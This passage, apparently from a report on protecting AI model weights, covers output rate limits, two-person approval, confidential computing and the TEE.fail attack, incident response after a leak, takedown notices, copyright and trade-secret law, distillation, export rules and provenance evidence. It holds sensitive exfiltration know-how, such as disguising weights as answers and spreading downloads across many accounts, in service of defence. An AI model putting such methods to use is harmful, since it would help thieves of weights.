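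Such a cap doesn't work for a popular public service. A service that sends a billion two-kilobyte answers a day sends out two terabytes, which may be more than the size of its model's weights, and an intruder who controlled the server could disguise the weights as answers. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can receive text, for example to 100 tokens a second. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so one account would need about 150 years to receive a terabyte. But 20,000 accounts, as many as one distillation network ran at once, could receive it in under three days, so the developer has to watch for coordinated accounts here too.

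RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. The two groups may have disagreed because they had different machines in mind. A research server can tolerate a much lower limit than a public service.

### Two approvals, fewer copies and protected chips

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights stops a lone insider, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's account. Two people who conspire can still get in, and the rule fails if an administrator can skip the second approval in an emergency. RAND therefore insists that nobody should be able to bypass the rule. The rule also slows researchers, who have to wait for approval, and an approver who gets fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

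Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the risk that someone steals a forgotten, less secure one. Even during an emergency, a company can overlook a copy. OpenAI found another checkpoint of the model family involved in the Hugging Face attack six days after it had locked down that family's weights. At level 3, RAND would let 20 people make copies, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network and 100 run programs under an output limit. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to people numbering in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

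Everyone else would use the weights through a program that can't easily reveal them. Such a program is hard to write, because even a function that returns a single weight on request lets a thief copy all of them by calling it for each weight in turn. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to replace it or work in the isolated room.

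Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. When the machine starts, the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. A separate server checks the hash against a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it matches. A cloud administrator who copies the machine's ordinary memory gets unreadable data. Researchers have less flexibility, because changing one line of a program changes its hash, and someone must approve the new version.

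RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on this technology that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracts the keys used to verify the software. The equipment costs less than $1,000, but the attacker needs physical access to the server, so a developer that uses protected chips still needs guards and locked doors.

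Technical controls don't cover what employees say. According to Mint, OpenAI warns staff about a spy who befriended an employee at a playground by turning up regularly with a child. The company also tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. These precautions protect research secrets more than weights, but an employee befriended by a spy may later be willing to copy the weights.

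### What developers claim about their security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protection for the model's weights. It listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs. It had also begun to limit outgoing data, but called these limits preliminary and expected that lowering them enough to make theft very difficult would take time. In its fuller report, Anthropic said that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

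These controls mainly targeted sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, roughly as RAND's level 3 does. But the company's policy excluded insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state, so it promised less than level 3 in that respect. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 policy does require protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry count chief executives among them, and refers to RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also uses RAND's levels, recommending higher ones for more dangerous capabilities.

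A policy describes what a company intends to do, whereas the December 2026 report that leading laboratories were at or just below level 3 concerned actual assessments. That report remains unverified. Anthropic says that since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's published contents list shows that at least one of these reports has a section on weight security, but reviewing a report does not test that security by trying to break in.

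In a later study of nuclear, chemical and health-care security, RAND found that effective security rules depend on capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. AI developers have written many requirements for themselves, but outsiders have few ways to verify compliance, and customers or governments can't easily penalise failures they never hear about.

### The first days after a leak

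The developer first has to confirm what data left its systems. Logs of outgoing traffic can rule out some possibilities. If a server that holds a 130-gigabyte model sent out only nine gigabytes in the relevant period, nobody copied the whole model from it over the network, even quantised to 4 bits per weight. If the files have appeared in public, the developer can compare their hashes with those of its checkpoints. A match identifies the version, but quantising a file changes its hash, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a copy, and the developer then needs to compare the weights.

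The developer should revoke access next, without waiting for a complete answer if an intruder may still be inside. Switching off a compromised machine erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's programs and keys. A response team can instead disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory and disk before shutting it down. The team should also stop the automatic deletion of old logs, since many systems keep them for only a few weeks.

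The developer should save public evidence before asking anyone to remove the leaked file. A download page may show the uploader's name, the time of posting and the number of downloads, all of which may vanish with the file. The developer can ask the host to keep the account's records while the developer seeks a court order for them. It should also keep a signed record of who handled each piece of evidence, in case an opponent later claims that someone altered it.

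Customers whose data the developer used for fine-tuning need to know about the leak, because the model may repeat parts of that data. So do cloud companies that host the model, which may need to check their own systems. Reporting deadlines may also apply. Under the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, developers of the most capable models must report the theft of weights within five days of learning of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days, but it requires developers to report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so even theft by a foreign government may not have to be reported under that law.

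The developer should ask hosts to remove the files only after these steps, though several teams can work at once and the whole sequence may take less than a day. The search for derivative models lasts much longer. The developer can use names and file hashes to find copies that no one has tried to disguise. To find others, it can test the most downloaded models of a suitable size and any commercial service that suddenly performs like its own. Testing thousands of models will produce some false matches, so the developer should examine each match more closely before accusing anyone.

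### What takedown notices achieve

Takedown requests usually rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law from 1998. A host that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice avoids liability for what its users posted. If the uploader objects, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the notice goes to court. The host doesn't have to decide whether the copyright exists, so a removal isn't evidence that it does.

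Meta's takedown notices after the LLaMA leak got some files removed from Hugging Face and GitHub but left the torrent working, so anyone determined to get the weights still could. The notices probably had more effect on companies, which had a reason to avoid a model whose owner was objecting in public. They also put Meta's objection on record. After Meta published Llama 2, it had much less reason to pursue copies of the first model.

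Mistral's chief executive only suggested that miqu's uploader consider attribution. This did the company no harm and kept the goodwill of the hobbyists who used its published models. One participant in *Ethical issue(s)* urged Hugging Face to contact Mistral before deleting anything. This was sound legal advice because a copyright notice has to come from the owner or someone acting for them. Miqu stayed online, but so did LLaMA, despite the notices. Mistral's response was reasonable for an old model, but responding the same way to a leak of a current one could make it harder to argue later that the company had tried to keep the weights secret.

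A developer can also request too many takedowns. After Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in March 2026, its takedown notice reportedly affected about 8,100 GitHub repositories, including legitimate copies of the company's own public repository. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it. These figures come from News Anyway's *Inside Anthropic’s Race to Contain the Leak of the Code Behind Claude* (2026), which is presented as written by Claude, so they should be treated with caution. Checking file hashes before sending a notice would help avoid such mistakes. Under the 1998 law, a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing may have to pay damages.

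### Does copyright protect weights?

No US court appears to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyright clearly covers the programs that people write to train and run a model, but the weights are calculated by a training algorithm. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. That case concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own, so it doesn't settle the status of weights.

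A developer claiming copyright in a model's weights could argue that its staff shaped them by choosing the data, the architecture and the training settings. An opponent would reply that nobody chose the value of any particular weight, and that the staff's choices were meant to make the model work better, not to express anything. The cost of training doesn't support the developer's claim, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone can't earn copyright. The opponent seems to have the better argument for most of the weights, though a court might give some protection to a model whose makers had selected its training examples with unusual care.

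The answer could differ elsewhere. British law has long protected some computer-generated works without a human author, although the government has consulted on ending this. The European Union gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in a database. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that investment in creating the data doesn't count, and training arguably creates the weights, so this right may not cover them.

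Courts have looked more closely at whether weights infringe other people's copyright. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because the weights did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

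If copyright doesn't protect model weights, a copyright notice against a leaked model has a weak legal basis, and a licence would work only as a contract. It would bind the researchers who accepted Meta's terms but not a stranger who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent.

### When does publication end a trade secret?

Trade-secret law fits private weights better because it doesn't require a human author. Under US federal law, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it. Access lists, confidentiality agreements and the controls described above help prove that the owner took reasonable measures. A developer that had sent identical, unmarked files to hundreds of people who had no duty to keep them secret would have a much weaker case.

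The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who took it by improper means, or who acquired it when they knew or had reason to know that someone else had taken it that way. Prosecutors can use the criminal version of this law against an insider at an AI company, as they did with Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026. Ding had kept Google's documents off public sites, so nobody could claim that they had become common knowledge.

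A public torrent can end a model's trade secret protection even if the person who posted it had no right to. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court held that a trade secret can survive publication that is obscure or brief, but that a program for unlocking DVDs had spread too widely online by the time the secret's owner sought an order against Bunner. By the same reasoning, a file that ten people download before its removal might remain a secret, but LLaMA almost certainly would not. The developer therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to act within hours.

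The original leaker remains liable after the weights are no longer secret, because the loss of secrecy is the harm the owner suffered. But a developer is unlikely to recover the value of a leading model from a customer's employee. It would have a better chance of recovering money from a company that obtained the weights before they became public and built a product on them.

### Breach of contract and distillation

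Distillation doesn't involve taking a model's weights, so a developer whose model has been distilled usually relies first on its terms of use. Leading developers' terms commonly forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. The NSA, CISA and FBI stated in their September 2026 advisory that the Chinese companies' methods violated such terms, though this is the agencies' view and not a court ruling.

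The developer first has to show that the defendant accepted the terms. The agencies describe requests reaching American models through cloud companies, legitimate resellers, and unofficial resellers called "transfer stations". If a transfer station opened the account, the contract may be with the station. A company that buys old conversations may never have accepted the terms.

American courts have enforced terms of use in similar disputes. In 2022, a federal judge in California found that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by copying members' profiles and using fake accounts, and hiQ later accepted a judgment of $500,000. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another judge in the same court dismissed X's contract claims over the copying of public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to use a contract to create its own version of copyright over its users' posts.

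A distiller could make the same argument, especially against a developer whose terms give customers the rights to their outputs. The developer could reply that it is enforcing the conditions of a paid service that the customer signed up for under a false name. This reply is good if there is evidence of fraud, but weaker if an honest customer trained a small model on answers it had paid for.

The developer also has to prove its loss. If a distiller paid the normal price for 20 million answers, the developer must show that it lost something more, such as customers who moved to the new model. Nobody can yet measure how much distillation contributed to a model's abilities, which makes that loss hard to prove. Even if the developer won, it might struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. A contract claim is therefore more useful for closing accounts and suing American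 resellers than for recovering the value of the abilities that were copied.

Trade-secret law might also reach some distillers, although it allows reverse engineering and the developer gives each answer to a customer who asked for it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone was free to request a few. A developer could argue that sending millions of prompts from fraudulent accounts is similar, but it would still have to identify the secret that the answers revealed. Hidden reasoning is a more promising candidate than final answers, because the developer has tried to conceal it.

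### Export rules after January 2025

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

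After the withdrawal, no enforced US rule required a licence simply because a file contained a powerful model's weights. Other restrictions remained, including those on dealing with sanctioned organisations and on helping foreign military or weapons programmes. In 2024, members of Congress had proposed the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the department clearer authority over AI exports, but it did not pass. The government can still act on particular models, as it did in its June 2026 order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

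An export rule would mainly affect lawful transfers, such as sending weights to a data centre abroad. It wouldn't stop a thief, who has already decided to break the law, but it would give prosecutors another charge against a smuggler. Whether the rule justifies the burden on developers depends on how often weights cross borders lawfully and how well the foreign sites protect them, and little public information exists on either.

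### Provenance tests as evidence

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges have considered whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it goes wrong. Since 2023, the rules have also explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. Opponents would object to a provenance test with no known false-positive rate, so its supporters would have to show how it performs on unrelated models that resemble the suspected copy.

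A developer can show that a particular recipient's copy contained a particular mark before the leak if it has a hash of the planted marks deposited in advance, a dated copy of the marked file, and a record of who received that file. The hash alone isn't enough because it doesn't prove that anyone put the marks in the model.

An independent tester makes the result more credible, especially if the tester doesn't know which model is under suspicion. For example, the developer's lawyer could give the tester the suspected model and 99 unrelated models under random labels. A tester who guessed would have a 1% chance of picking the suspected model. The other 99 should include models with the same architecture and purpose, because the suspected model might otherwise stand out for reasons unrelated to copying.

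The tester should also report every test, including those that found nothing. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, an unrelated model has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged as a copy at least once. A court that saw only the positive result would overestimate the evidence of copying.

Even a perfect test can show only that one model was derived from another, not that anyone stole it. To win a trade-secret case against a company that uses a descendant of miqu, Mistral would have to show that the company knew or should have known where the model came from. Messages between employees, payments and download records are better evidence of that than anything in the weights.

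A test can still be decisive early in a lawsuit, because American courts allow a case to proceed if the complaint makes a plausible claim. The developer can then demand the defendant's training records and model files. A match in the suspect service's outputs, together with a sudden, unexplained improvement in the service, could be enough to reach that stage. A court-appointed expert could then compare both sets of weights without showing either company the other's.

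No court or host is known to have acted on a statistical provenance test in any of the best-known disputes, those over LLaMA, Llama3-V, Composer 2 and Pangu. A developer that relies on such a test in court should therefore expect to spend much of the case defending the method.
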